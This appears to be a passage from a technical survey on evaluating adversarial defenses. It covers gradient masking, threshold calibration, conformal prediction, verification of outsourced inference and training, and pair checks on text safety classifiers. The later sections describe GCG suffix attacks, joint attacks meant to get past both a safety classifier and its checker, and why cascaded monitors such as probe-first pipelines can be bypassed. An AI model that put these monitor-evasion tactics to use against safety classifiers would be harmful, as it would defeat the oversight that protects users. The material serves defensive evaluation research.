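| + tuned steps, up to 100 draws, another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Accuracy was 13.8% and 15.9% under a separately developed attack, which starts with three times the permitted budget and shrinks it to 8/255. When Zhang and colleagues kept the more successful of the two attacks for each image, accuracy was 10.9% and 13.6%. They did not test the strongest versions of the defense, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them.

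Zhang and colleagues originally reported accuracy near zero, but that result was wrong. Fort (2025) explained in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that their first attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the 8/255 limit from the start of each round instead of from the original picture, so the total change could reach 160/255. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the attacked images and tested them on the original defense with a separate program.

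Fort also tested a stronger version of the defense, which uses all 54 layers of a ResNet-152. It kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under attacks within the budget, a figure Fort called preliminary. That result is consistent with the 14% for a weaker version, and both are far below 48%.

Fort also argued that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures of the defense, because they change what people see too. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of labels, agreed with the model that an attacked picture of a house showed a road and that an attacked picture of the sea showed a mountain. But two pictures can't show how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their attacks produced changes a person could interpret. Fort and Lakshminarayanan do not appear to have published a later version of the defense.

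### A small front end that stops PGD

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found severe gradient masking in a network without random noise, CrossMax or any other obvious source of it. They put a standard denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, froze the classifier, and trained only the denoiser on attacked images, with a tiny learning rate and for at most one pass through the data. Every part of the combined network has a usable derivative, and the denoiser barely changes the image.

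That last property makes the front end easy to bypass. The attacker computes the gradient as if the front end weren't there, then tests the altered image on the complete model. The table gives accuracy for ResNet-18s on 500 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. In a random trio, one of three networks is drawn at random to answer each query.

| Model | No attack | PGD, 50 steps | Square Attack | PGD bypassing the front end, 10 steps |
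|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91% | 0% | 1% | – |
| One network with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random trio | 92% | 2% | 76% | – |
| Random trio with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

PGD fails against the front end, but Square Attack, which uses no gradients, succeeds. Against the random trio, PGD succeeds and Square Attack fails, because Square Attack compares the model's outputs across queries and the random draw makes those comparisons unreliable. A model with both features resists both attacks even though it has almost no robustness.

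The most extreme case was a random trio whose classifiers were adversarially trained with a budget of only 2/255. Its accuracy was 94.4% on clean images and 90.8% under AutoAttack, far above the best network on RobustBench. Attacks built without the front ends reduced its accuracy to 18.2%.

Developers can also randomize a model by accident. Some networks switch off random units during training, and they keep doing so during the test if the developer forgets to take them out of training mode. When AutoAttack detects randomness, it only prints a warning that is easy to miss.

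### Telling robustness from a failed attack

If a model has random parts, the tester should average the gradient over more and more draws until accuracy stops falling. In *DRIFT* (2025), a defense built on random filters lost about 19 points of robust accuracy at 8/255 when the attack averaged over 20 draws instead of five. The increase from 10 to 20 draws accounted for 6.3 of those points, so 20 may not have been enough. Averaging can take a lot of computing resources, especially for defenses that clean each image through a long random process. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) proposes a way to reduce the memory needed.

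Averaging removes noise but not a consistent error. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) makes this point about a defense that always shifts the direction an attacker sees. If a component gives misleading gradients, the tester has to replace it with something similar that gives useful ones. A plain average worked for CrossMax, and leaving out the front end worked for Boytsov's models. A poor replacement can weaken the attack, but it can't exaggerate the attack's success as long as the tester runs the final images through the real system.

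If an attack without gradients does better than PGD, the gradients are probably misleading. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) made this comparison for a range of classifiers and found gradient masking in one. Passing the test means much less for a randomized model, because Square Attack, a common gradient-free attack, is generally weak against such models. For Boytsov's most extreme trio, adding Square Attack lowered accuracy only from 92.4% to 90.8%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 81.8% accuracy under Square Attack and 76.6% under AutoAttack with averaging, and treats the lower accuracy under AutoAttack as a sign that the gradients are informative. It also acknowledges that its transfer attacks point to a lower true accuracy.

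Another useful check is to test accuracy at a larger attack budget. At 255/255, the attacker can replace the picture with any other, so accuracy should be 0%. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a ResNet-20 still had 16% accuracy at that budget under one iterative attack because of gradient masking. More steps should also lower accuracy or leave it unchanged. If accuracy is still falling at the end of the test, the attack needs more steps. If it rises, as it did with Dbouk and Shanbhag's restarts, the attack is probably optimizing the wrong loss.

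*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026) made four such checks a condition for claiming robustness, and all 50 of its test cases passed. However, each check used only one example per case. One check required the attack's loss to rise or stay level as the budget grew, but the procedure carried successful changes over to larger budgets, which guaranteed this result. Without the carryover, the loss met the requirement in 35 of 40 distinct runs.

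### How many queries are enough?

Testers can also run several attacks and keep the best result for each image, as AutoAttack does. AttackBench, described in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), ranks individual attacks under a fixed limit on queries. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used AttackBench's scoring method to build ensembles of attacks. They counted each forward or backward pass through the model as one query. Starting with no attacks, they repeatedly added the run that improved the result most per query, and saved the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

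They tested the 4,000-query and 12,000-query ensembles on 13 robust classifiers that had not been used to choose the attacks. Under L∞ budgets, the extra queries lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points, and AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average. Extra queries mattered more under other budgets. With an L2 budget, one ImageNet classifier had 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, 16.8% under the 4,000-query ensemble and 15.5% under the 12,000-query one. With an L1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 7.0% to 4.4%.

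Because each larger ensemble includes the smaller one, more queries can lower the measured accuracy but not raise it. A tester can therefore reject a new defense after 4,000 queries if its accuracy is already lower than an established defense's was after 12,000. If its accuracy is higher, the tester needs to run more queries before comparing the two.

Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their attack ensembles contain only gradient attacks and so can't reliably test defenses that mask gradients. Attacking random defenses also takes far more queries. Zhang and colleagues used up to 400 steps with up to 100 draws per step against *Ensemble everything everywhere*. That is up to 40,000 gradients per image, or 80,000 queries by Scionis's count, nearly seven times as many as the largest of Scionis's ensembles uses.

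## What does calibrating the threshold fix, and what success remains?

Calibrating a check's threshold on ordinary inputs sets its false-positive rate but not the share of attacks that get through, because the calibration uses no attacked inputs.

### A quantile of ordinary scores

Suppose that higher scores are more suspicious and the defender wants to reject at most a share α of ordinary inputs. The defender sorts n calibration scores from lowest to highest and takes as the threshold the score in position

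k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The check then rejects any later input that scores above the threshold.

With 99 calibration images and an α of 5%, k is 95. If a new ordinary image comes from the same source as the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The check rejects it only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

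This reasoning requires the new input and the calibration inputs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. It doesn't require the score to separate attacks from ordinary inputs. A check that scored inputs at random would also reject 5% of ordinary inputs, along with 5% of attacks.

The 5% false-positive rate is an average over all the calibration sets the defender might have drawn, so a threshold chosen from a small set can give a rate far from 5%. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation for a detector on CIFAR-10. With 100 calibration images, the false-positive rate on other images averaged 5.25%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With 2,500 images, the standard deviation was 0.25 points.

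*Neyman–Pearson calibration* is a stricter rule that also limits the risk of an unlucky calibration set. The defender chooses α and a small probability δ, then sets the threshold high enough that the true false-positive rate exceeds α with probability at most δ. Wan and Yang (2026) used it in *VoteAlign* with 50,000 images, α = 0.1% and δ = 5%. The ordinary rule would leave about 50 images above the threshold, while this one leaves about 38. With fewer than 2,995 images, no threshold taken from the set would meet those targets, because even the highest score would have more than a 5% chance of being too low.

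Neither rule limits how many attacks succeed. The pair verifier that Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained on joint attacks accepted about 57% of the inputs that fooled its classifier, with a threshold meant to reject 5% of ordinary inputs. At these rates, a service that received 100,000 ordinary inputs and 100 attacks that fooled the classifier would raise 5,000 false alarms, catch 43 attacks and miss 57. About one alarm in 117 would be an attack, even though the calibration had worked as intended by rejecting 5% of ordinary inputs.

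### One threshold, two attackers

Yun and colleagues' detector checks for inconsistencies between the layers of a single classifier. The researchers observed that an attack's effect on the network's activations often grows sharply at a few layers, which rarely happens with harmless changes such as cropping. One part of the detector uses small networks, trained on ordinary images, to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. Its score is high if the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. The other part applies slight, learned transformations to the image and measures how much the prediction changes relative to the activations. The detector puts both scores on a common scale, squares them and adds them.

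Yun and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. In one test, the attacker ran PGD against the classifier alone. In another, the attacker also included the detector's score in the loss. An attack succeeds if it fools the classifier and the detector accepts the image.

| False-positive rate | Ordinary images accepted and labeled correctly | Success, attacker ignores detector | Success, adaptive attacker |
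|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.7% | 0.7% | 79.3% |
| 10% | 84.7% | 0.3% | 74.0% |
| 25% | 71.7% | 0.1% | 55.5% |
| 50% | 48.7% | 0.05% | 31.5% |

At a false-positive rate of 5%, the adaptive attacker succeeds about a hundred times as often as the non-adaptive one. The defender can lower the threshold to catch more attacks, but even a check that rejects half of all ordinary images lets almost a third of the adaptive attacks through.

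The true residual success rate may be even higher. Yun and colleagues tried three weights for the detector's score in the attacker's loss, and the success rate rose with each increase. They did not test any weight above the one used in the table.

Yun and colleagues got a much better result by adding the detector to an adversarially trained classifier. Only 6.7% of adaptive attacks succeeded at a false-positive rate of 5%. But in another of their experiments with adversarially trained classifiers, an adaptive attack succeeded about 17% of the time against the most robust one. They acknowledge that stronger optimization and repeated restarts still need testing.

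### When the ordinary inputs change

Calibration also guarantees the false-positive rate only while ordinary inputs resemble the calibration set. Yun and colleagues calibrated their detector on unaltered CIFAR-10 images for a rate of 5%, then ran it on images they had changed in harmless ways. Changes in brightness or contrast made little difference, and blurring raised the rate only to 6.5%. But the detector rejected 35% of images with random noise and 79% of pixelated ones. When they set a new threshold for each kind of image, every rate returned to between 4.5% and 5.4%.

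A defender who doesn't know which changes to expect can calibrate on a mixture. Yun and colleagues tried this with a related score, which compares each altered image with its original and so would not work as a detector. They averaged the results over 12 combinations of datasets and networks. A threshold calibrated only on cropped images rejected 5% of cropped images, but 27% of mirrored and 22% of noisy ones. A threshold calibrated only on noisy images rejected 66% of cropped and 54% of mirrored images. A threshold calibrated on all three kinds rejected between 4.3% and 5.6% of each.

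The score caught 96% of attacks when the threshold was calibrated on cropped images, 80% with noisy images and 88% with the mixture. The threshold calibrated on noisy images therefore caught fewer attacks than the one calibrated on the mixture, and it also raised more false alarms.

Wan and Yang found even larger swings when they moved detectors for CLIP from one collection of images to another. They compared a threshold calibrated on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with one calibrated on 3,000 images from the new collection, both aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The table gives some results for satellite photographs and pictures of food and textures. The first figure in each cell is for the ImageNet threshold and the second is for the new one.

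| Detector and images | False-positive rate | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| GeoLID, satellite | 56.95% → 0.20% | 84% → 29% |
| Defend-CLIP, food | 0.00% → 0.10% | 35% → 89% |
| TTP, textures | 0.15% → 0.10% | 95% → 95% |
| VoteAlign, textures | 0.25% → 0.25% | 100% → 100% |

With the ImageNet threshold, GeoLID seemed to catch most attacks on satellite photographs, but it also rejected more than half of the ordinary photographs. With a threshold calibrated for satellite photographs, it caught only 29% of attacks. By contrast, the ImageNet threshold for Defend-CLIP was too high for pictures of food, so recalibration let Defend-CLIP catch many more attacks while adding very few false alarms.

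Wan and Yang's own detector, VoteAlign, gave the same results with both thresholds on all three collections. It averages the scores of three small models that read CLIP's inner layers, and rejects an image only if the average exceeds the calibrated threshold and a separate linear classifier also classifies the image as an attack. Calibration doesn't move the linear classifier's boundary. Requiring both conditions can only remove alarms, so the false-positive guarantee for the average also covers the whole detector. On ImageNet, VoteAlign raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 ordinary images, below the target of 100, and caught 99.97% of attacks by 40-step PGD with a budget of 3/255.

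None of the attacks in these recalibration experiments were adaptive. In Yun and colleagues' mixture experiment and in all of Wan and Yang's tests, the attacker targeted only the classifier, and the detector then scored the finished images. VoteAlign's 99.97% should therefore be compared with Yun and colleagues' result for the attacker who ignores the detector. VoteAlign uses CLIP layers that the attacker already has gradients for, and an attacker could add both of its conditions to the loss. Until someone tries this, it is unknown how often attacks would still succeed against VoteAlign.

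### Conformal prediction under attack

*Conformal prediction* uses the same quantile to return a set of labels instead of a single one. The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This probability is called the coverage.

In the common split version, the defender takes calibration images with known labels and computes a score for each,

S(x, y) = 1 − f_y(x)

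where f_y(x) is the probability that the model gives to the true label y. The score is high when the model is unsure of the right answer or wrong. The defender finds the threshold Q that about 90% of the scores don't exceed. For a new image, the set then contains every label with a probability of at least 1 − Q. If Q is 0.7 and the model gives "dog" 0.55, "cat" 0.35 and "horse" 0.10, the set is "dog" and "cat".

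The 90% guarantee follows from the same ranking argument as before. The true label's score on a new image is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores, so it falls above Q at most 10% of the time.

This argument fails if an attacker chooses the new image because of its score. Suppose the picture shows a dog, and a small perturbation lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.55 to 0.25. The true label's score is now 0.75, so "dog" drops out of the set. If the attacker can do this to every image, coverage falls to zero, even though the defender calibrated correctly. A larger calibration set wouldn't help, since it only estimates Q more precisely for unattacked images.

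The defender can restore some of the guarantee by attacking the calibration images before setting the threshold. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) analyzes what happens when the calibration attack and the real attack differ in strength. If the defender uses the same attack at the same strength, the calibration and test images are exchangeable again and the original guarantee holds. A stronger calibration attack raises the threshold, which makes the prediction sets larger and increases coverage.

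The defender usually doesn't know how strong the real attack will be. Qian and Xing therefore ask for which strengths coverage stays within a band, such as 87% to 93% for a target of 90%. For small perturbations, they derive a range of strengths with the length

β / (‖∇f‖ · g)

β is the tolerance on each side, which is three percentage points in this example. ‖∇f‖ measures how quickly the true label's probability changes with the input, and g measures how many images lie close to the threshold. The strength of the calibration attack doesn't appear in the formula. Calibrating on a stronger attack moves the range toward stronger attacks but doesn't lengthen it.

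Suppose that coverage falls by one percentage point for every extra 1/255 of attack strength. The range is then 6/255 long. If the defender chooses a calibration attack that centers the range on 4/255, coverage stays between 87% and 93% for attacks from 1/255 to 7/255. Stronger attacks push coverage below 87%. On unattacked images, coverage is above 93%, so users get sets that are larger and less informative than necessary. A model whose output changes more slowly with the input has a longer range.

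This protects only against attacks like the one used in calibration. Qian and Xing's experiments use an attack with a single gradient step, and PGD with the same perturbation budget usually lowers the true label's probability further. An adaptive attacker can also choose an attack after learning which one the defender used. Coverage is how often the set contains the true label, so guaranteeing it doesn't limit how often the set also contains the attacker's label.

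### When the verifier can repeat the computation

Calibrated thresholds have withstood adaptive attacks much better in a different setting, where a customer pays a remote provider to run a model. The provider might use a smaller model to save money, or tamper with the computation to change the answer. A verifier checks for this by repeating the computation on the same input and comparing the results.

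The results rarely match exactly, even if everyone is honest. Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations matters, and different graphics processors add numbers in different orders. In the common 32-bit format, computing 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting first gives 1. The verifier has to allow for such differences without leaving room for tampering.

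In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) calibrate this allowance separately for each operator (a single step such as a matrix multiplication). They ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of graphics processor, and recorded how far each operator's outputs differed between processors. They then computed percentiles 1 to 100 of these differences for each operator, took the largest value observed at each percentile, and multiplied it by three to get the threshold. A provider's result has to stay below the threshold at every percentile.

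They then attacked the check with a version of PGD. The attacker knows the model, the input and the thresholds, and adds a small perturbation to each operator's output to change the final answer to a chosen label or word. After every gradient step, the attack shrinks any perturbation that the check would reject. Each input had five targets, from close runners-up to very unlikely answers.

Yao and colleagues compared these empirical thresholds with two theoretical limits on rounding error. The deterministic limit assumes that all rounding errors push in the same direction, while the probabilistic limit assumes that many cancel out. The table shows the attack success rate, with ranges covering the different kinds of target.

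| Model | Empirical thresholds | Probabilistic limit | Deterministic limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (images) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERT-large (text classification) | 0% | 0% | 14.6–58.6% |
| Qwen3-8B (language model) | 0% | 0.6–2.4% | 6.4–12.6% |

When Yao and colleagues loosened the empirical thresholds by a factor of three, the attack success rate remained 0%. Even then, failed attacks closed on average no more than 12% of the gap between the original answer and the target. With 1,250 attempts, this result is still compatible with a true success rate of about 0.2%. The check raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest runs.

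The deterministic limit should never reject an honest calculation, but it let through up to 59% of attacks on BERT-large because it is too loose. When a computer adds 4,096 numbers, the deterministic limit allows an error of about 4,096 rounding units, while the probabilistic limit allows about 4 × √4,096, or 256. In the two language models, the differences Yao and colleagues observed were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits, and an attacker can exploit that entire gap.

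### The same idea applied to training

A provider that trains a model for a customer could plant a specific error in it. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) verifies training by repeating parts of it and comparing the resulting gradients, again with a calibrated percentile profile. In the paper's adaptive attack, the provider adds a second gradient to each training update to push the model toward a chosen wrong answer, and makes this addition as large as the check allows.

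They gave the attacker four different checks to get past on Qwen3-4B, a small language model:

- Looking for signs that the model has memorized the declared training data left a success rate of 86%, the same as with no check.
- Comparing the model's behavior with that of six honestly trained copies left 64%.
- Repeating each training step and measuring the overall distance between the two sets of weights left 0%.
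- OVIG's own rule also left 0%, and it limited the attacker to an addition about 100 times smaller than the distance rule did.

The two successful rules differ more when the verifier repeats longer stretches of training, which requires storing fewer intermediate copies of the model. Honest runs drift further apart over longer stretches, so a limit on the overall distance has to be looser. With 2,000-step stretches, the attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded 100% of the time under the distance rule and 0% under OVIG's. On ResNet-152, the distance rule let 60% of attacks through even when the verifier repeated single steps. A single distance can hide a change concentrated in a few weights, whereas a percentile profile limits the size of differences across the whole distribution.

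OVIG's 0% applies only to the parts of training that the verifiers repeat. To save computation, Su and colleagues suggest auditing a random 5% or 10% of the stretches. At 5%, a provider that tampers with a single stretch has a 95% chance of escaping the audit. The protocol relies on a deposit, which the provider loses if caught, to deter tampering. In a test without the check, tampering with 100 of 10,000 steps was enough to produce each of ten chosen errors, and the model's overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

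*Federated learning* allows an even clearer comparison between checks that repeat a computation and checks that don't. Many clients train a shared model on their own private data and send only gradients to a server. *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) repeats a client's calculation inside secure multi-party computation, which lets several machines compute together without any of them seeing the data. The arithmetic in secure multi-party computation differs from that of a graphics processor, so *OPFL* calibrates the allowed difference on 100 honest training steps.

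A separate adaptive PGD attack was built for each of five checks. The attacker changes the submitted gradient so that, after the update, the model gets a previously correct prediction wrong. The attacks used seven strengths, from 1% of the honest gradient's length to ten times its length, and the table gives the highest success rate for each check.

| Check | LeNet (images) | BERT-Base (text) | Qwen3-0.6B (language model) |
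|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 35% |
| Limit on the gradient's length | 90.5% | 33.5% | 7% |
| Limit on its largest entry | 99.5% | 37.5% | 32% |
| Distance from a gradient on public data | 89.5% | 32% | 7% |
| Randomized test of its length | 98.0% | 34.5% | 12.4% |
| OPFL: difference from the repeated calculation | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The defender calibrated all five checks on honest training steps. But the first four only test whether the gradient resembles an honest one, and many harmful gradients do. OPFL tests whether the gradient is the one this client should have computed from this data. The attacks never used perturbations smaller than 1% of the gradient's length. This probably matters little for a single update, since 1% perturbations changed no predictions even without a check. Su and colleagues did not test whether smaller changes could add up over many rounds.

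Calibration still needs enough data. After 20 calibration steps, OPFL wrongly rejected 32.4% of honest BERT-Base updates when the texts were twice as long as those used for calibration. The rate fell to 4.1% with 50 steps and to zero with 100.

### Why a reference answer makes the problem easier

A verifier that repeats a computation can reproduce the correct answer, apart from numerical noise. In TAO's tests this noise was typically between 0.000001 and 0.00001 per operator, and an attacker needed much larger changes to alter the final answer. The defender can therefore set the threshold above all the differences between honest runs and still below the changes an attacker needs. The attacker also cannot change the reference, because the verifier computes it independently.

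An image classifier has no such reference, since a defender who already knew the right label wouldn't need the classifier. The threshold has to accept ordinary photographs, which differ in lighting, angle and background by far more than a perturbation of 8/255. Attacked images can therefore score in the same range as ordinary ones, and no threshold separates the two. The attacker also controls the input that the check scores.

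For the same reason, repeating a computation doesn't protect against adversarial examples. If someone submits a picture of a cat that makes the model answer "dog", an honest provider returns "dog". The verifier runs the same model on the same picture, also gets "dog", and accepts the result. Su and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in OPFL, where a client that trains correctly on deliberately mislabeled data passes the check.

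## Do second-model checks hold for text safety classifiers and vision-language models?

A text safety classifier reads a message to or from a language model and estimates the probability that the message is harmful. It has no reference answer to check this estimate against either, but a second classifier can check it.

The methods from the image experiments don't apply directly to text. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, describes two obstacles. Text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attacker can't change a token slightly the way they can make a pixel slightly brighter. There is also no obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences, since changing one word can preserve the meaning or reverse it.

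Attackers get around the first obstacle by using the gradient as a rough guide. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and attackers use the gradient with respect to those numbers to find replacement tokens that might lower the loss. They try some of these on the model, keep the best, and repeat. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes an early version, HotFlip (2018), and a widely used one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG, 2023). Swapping a token is a large jump, so the gradient predicts its effect poorly. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call such searches extremely inefficient and close to random, and note that people still find stronger attacks by hand. A text classifier that withstands a gradient attack may therefore still be easy to fool.

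The second obstacle is that text attacks have no natural limit on how much the attacker may change the input. For images, a limit such as 8/255 on the change to each pixel makes sense because replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog isn't an interesting attack. But a language model should never produce harmful output, whatever the input, so the attacker may write anything. Text results therefore have no equivalent of accuracy at 8/255, and each result applies only to the attacks the researchers ran.

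### Comparing two classifiers' scores

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a pair verifier that compares scores. The main classifier was a version of DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, trained to score each prompt from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). It blocks prompts that score 0.5 or more. Leong attacked it with GCG on 100 prompts, adding 20 tokens to each. Afterward, 49 prompts scored below 0.5, including two that had scored below it before the attack.

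A second classifier, which the attack had not targeted, then scored the same 49 prompts. The check raises an alarm if the two scores differ by more than they do on 95% of ordinary inputs. Llama Guard 3, a much larger safety model from Meta, flagged 37 of the 49 (75.5%). Text-Moderation, which has the same architecture as the main classifier but different training, flagged 46 (93.9%). About 12 of the 100 attempts would therefore have got past both models with Llama Guard as the check, and about three with Text-Moderation.

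Both checks together caught 48 of the 49, and adding a third classifier caught no more. But each extra check adds false alarms, and Leong did not raise the thresholds to compensate.

Gibberish alone rarely triggered the check. When Leong added 20 random tokens to the same 49 prompts, the comparison with Llama Guard raised an alarm on only six, probably because random tokens seldom fool the main classifier, so the two scores stay close. The GCG attacks also transferred poorly. In a separate test, none of 50 successful attacks on DeBERTa moved Llama Guard's score from unsafe to safe. Some of the 12 attacks that Llama Guard missed may therefore be prompts that it already scored low before the attack.

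A general-purpose language model can also be the second classifier if the developer instructs it to rate each prompt. In Leong's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rated 41 of the 49 attacked prompts as unsafe and wrongly flagged seven of 1,000 ordinary ones. Most of the 20 general models in the detailed comparison gave nearly the same ratings with and without the added tokens, so they seem to have judged the request itself. But GPT-4o mini caught only 31 of the 49 when the prompts were in Spanish. Three reasoning models returned no score for any of 100 prompts when Leong limited their replies to 16 tokens, because hidden reasoning used up all 16. A system that treats an empty reply as "safe" would have accepted all 100 prompts without any error message.

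### When the attacker optimizes against both

For the joint attack, Leong used two versions of a larger DeBERTa model, saved at different points in the same training run. The attacker weighted the two models' losses equally. After 50 steps, both models' scores were below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts.

That 55% overstates the attack's success, because in five of the 11 successes at least one model had already scored the prompt as safe. Both models initially scored 13 of the prompts as unsafe, and the joint attack succeeded on six of those (46%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 71%). In an earlier run against the main model alone, one of six such prompts also got past the second model.

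A better attack might succeed more often, since Leong acknowledges that the search combined the two models' gradients in a way that isn't correct when the models represent tokens differently. But two versions of one model are probably easier to fool together than two unrelated models, and nobody has yet run the joint attack on DeBERTa and Llama Guard. Those two models also divide text differently, with 20 of DeBERTa's tokens becoming about 35 of Llama Guard's, so a swap that helps against one may disrupt progress against the other.

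### Why some attacks stall

Leong also tested an attacker who tries to keep the two scores close together. The attacker minimizes

L = f₍main₎ + λ · (f₍check₎ − f₍main₎)²

where f₍main₎ and f₍check₎ are the two models' scores and λ sets the penalty for disagreement. Suppose λ is 2 and the second model gives the prompt a score of 1, which the attack can't change. The loss then depends only on the main model's score:

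| Main model's score | Penalty for disagreement | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 1.125 | 1.375 |

The loss is lowest at 0.75, so the attack stops there, and the main model still blocks the prompt. In general, if the second score is fixed, the slope of the loss with respect to f₍main₎ is 1 − 2λ(f₍check₎ − f₍main₎). The slope is zero when the gap between the scores is 1/(2λ), which is 0.25 here. Beyond that gap, lowering the main score increases the disagreement penalty by more than it reduces the score.

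On the first pair of models, 14 of 20 attacks failed to bring the main score below 0.5. The median gap in those 14 was 0.250, and nine of them ended with a main score between 0.745 and 0.758, almost exactly as predicted. On a second pair, only three of ten attacks failed, but those three ended with similar gaps of 0.250, 0.250 and 0.242.

The formula predicts where a stalled attack stops but not how many attacks stall. It assumes that the second model's score stays fixed. If a token swap lowers both scores equally, the gap stays the same, the loss falls, and the attack can continue until both models accept the prompt. The second pair may have blocked fewer attacks because its scores moved together more often. Leong didn't record that pair's starting scores and could not identify the cause. Chance may also explain some of the difference, since the first pair blocked only 10 of 20 attacks when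 Leong repeated the test with new prompts.

The attacker also chooses λ. If the second model's score stays at 1, a stall can keep the main score above 0.5 only when λ is greater than 1. Across five values of λ, the share of blocked attacks rose from 25% at λ = 0.5 to 60% at λ = 8. A small λ isn't enough for the attacker, because the main score can then fall while the second stays high, which triggers the disagreement alarm. But the attacker can switch to the joint loss, which rewards lowering both scores. The 70% therefore measures how well one loss works, and Tramèr and colleagues found with image defenses that an attack can fail because its loss is badly chosen.

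### When both models agree

A disagreement check measures only the difference between two models' scores, so it gives the same result, 0.05, for harm scores of 0.95 and 0.90 as for scores of 0.05 and 0.10. In the first case the main model blocks the prompt, but in the second both models accept it and the check does not flag it, even if the prompt is harmful.

Leong saw a harmless case of this in a trial with two general-purpose language models. The models gave 50 harmful prompts average scores of 0.81 and 0.78, and the check flagged only one prompt. The main model recognized most of the prompts without help, so the low flag rate isn't a security failure. But the check would have flagged just as few if both models had been fooled.

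Safety classifiers sometimes fail on the same kinds of input. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) reports that prompts built on a different language model got past four safety classifiers about 82% of the time on average. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten classifiers, and all were less accurate on new prompts than on prompts from public benchmarks. The classifier with the highest overall accuracy fell from 91.0% on the benchmark prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

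Alternatively, a system can average the two scores and compare the result with a single threshold, so that two high scores count as strong evidence of harm instead of canceling out. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic. It combines a probe, a simple formula that reads the protected model's internal activations, with a separate language model that reads the conversation. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, this pair missed fewer harmful answers than either classifier alone, and fewer than a pair of separate language models. The scores of the probe and the language model were also less correlated than those of the two language models.

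To save computation, the production version runs the probe on every conversation and calls the language model only when the probe's score is high enough. In a one-month trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the language model, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Human testers made about 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,700 hours. They found one attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, and none that worked on all eight.

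The testers worked without the models' gradients, so this is strong evidence about attackers outside the company but little evidence about white-box attacks. If the probe's score stays low, the cascade doesn't run the second classifier, so an attacker only needs to fool the probe. The cascade in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also starts with a probe and uses two thresholds to decide when to call a language model that costs more to run.

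### Verifying answers about images

Vision-language models accept images, so an attacker can again adjust the input in small steps. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged none of a set of harmless images, but after pixel changes within 8/255 it flagged between 77% and 99% of them, depending on the test.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* studies a second model that checks answers instead of screening for harm. One model answers a question about an image. A second model, the verifier, comes from a different developer. It receives the image, question and answer, and scores how likely the answer is to be right. The attacker changes the image by at most 8/255 to raise the verifier's scores for wrong answers and lower them for right ones. The attack must leave the first model's answer unchanged, so any damage comes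 from the check alone.

The study measures the verifier by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means every right answer outscores every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Below 0.5, wrong answers usually get the higher scores, so a system that accepts high-scoring answers favors the wrong ones. The defender can't fix this by reversing the rule, because the reversed rule would fail on unattacked images.

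Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested twelve pairs drawn from four models. Each model answered questions in three pairs and served as verifier in three others. The table gives the average AUC.

| What the attacker could use | All 12 pairs | Nine pairs with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 | 0.688 |
| Only the answering model | 0.571 | 0.589 |
| The verifier's yes-or-no decisions | 0.601 | 0.620 |
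| The verifier's scores, with 600 queries | 0.480 | 0.496 |
| The verifier's gradients | 0.287 | 0.223 |

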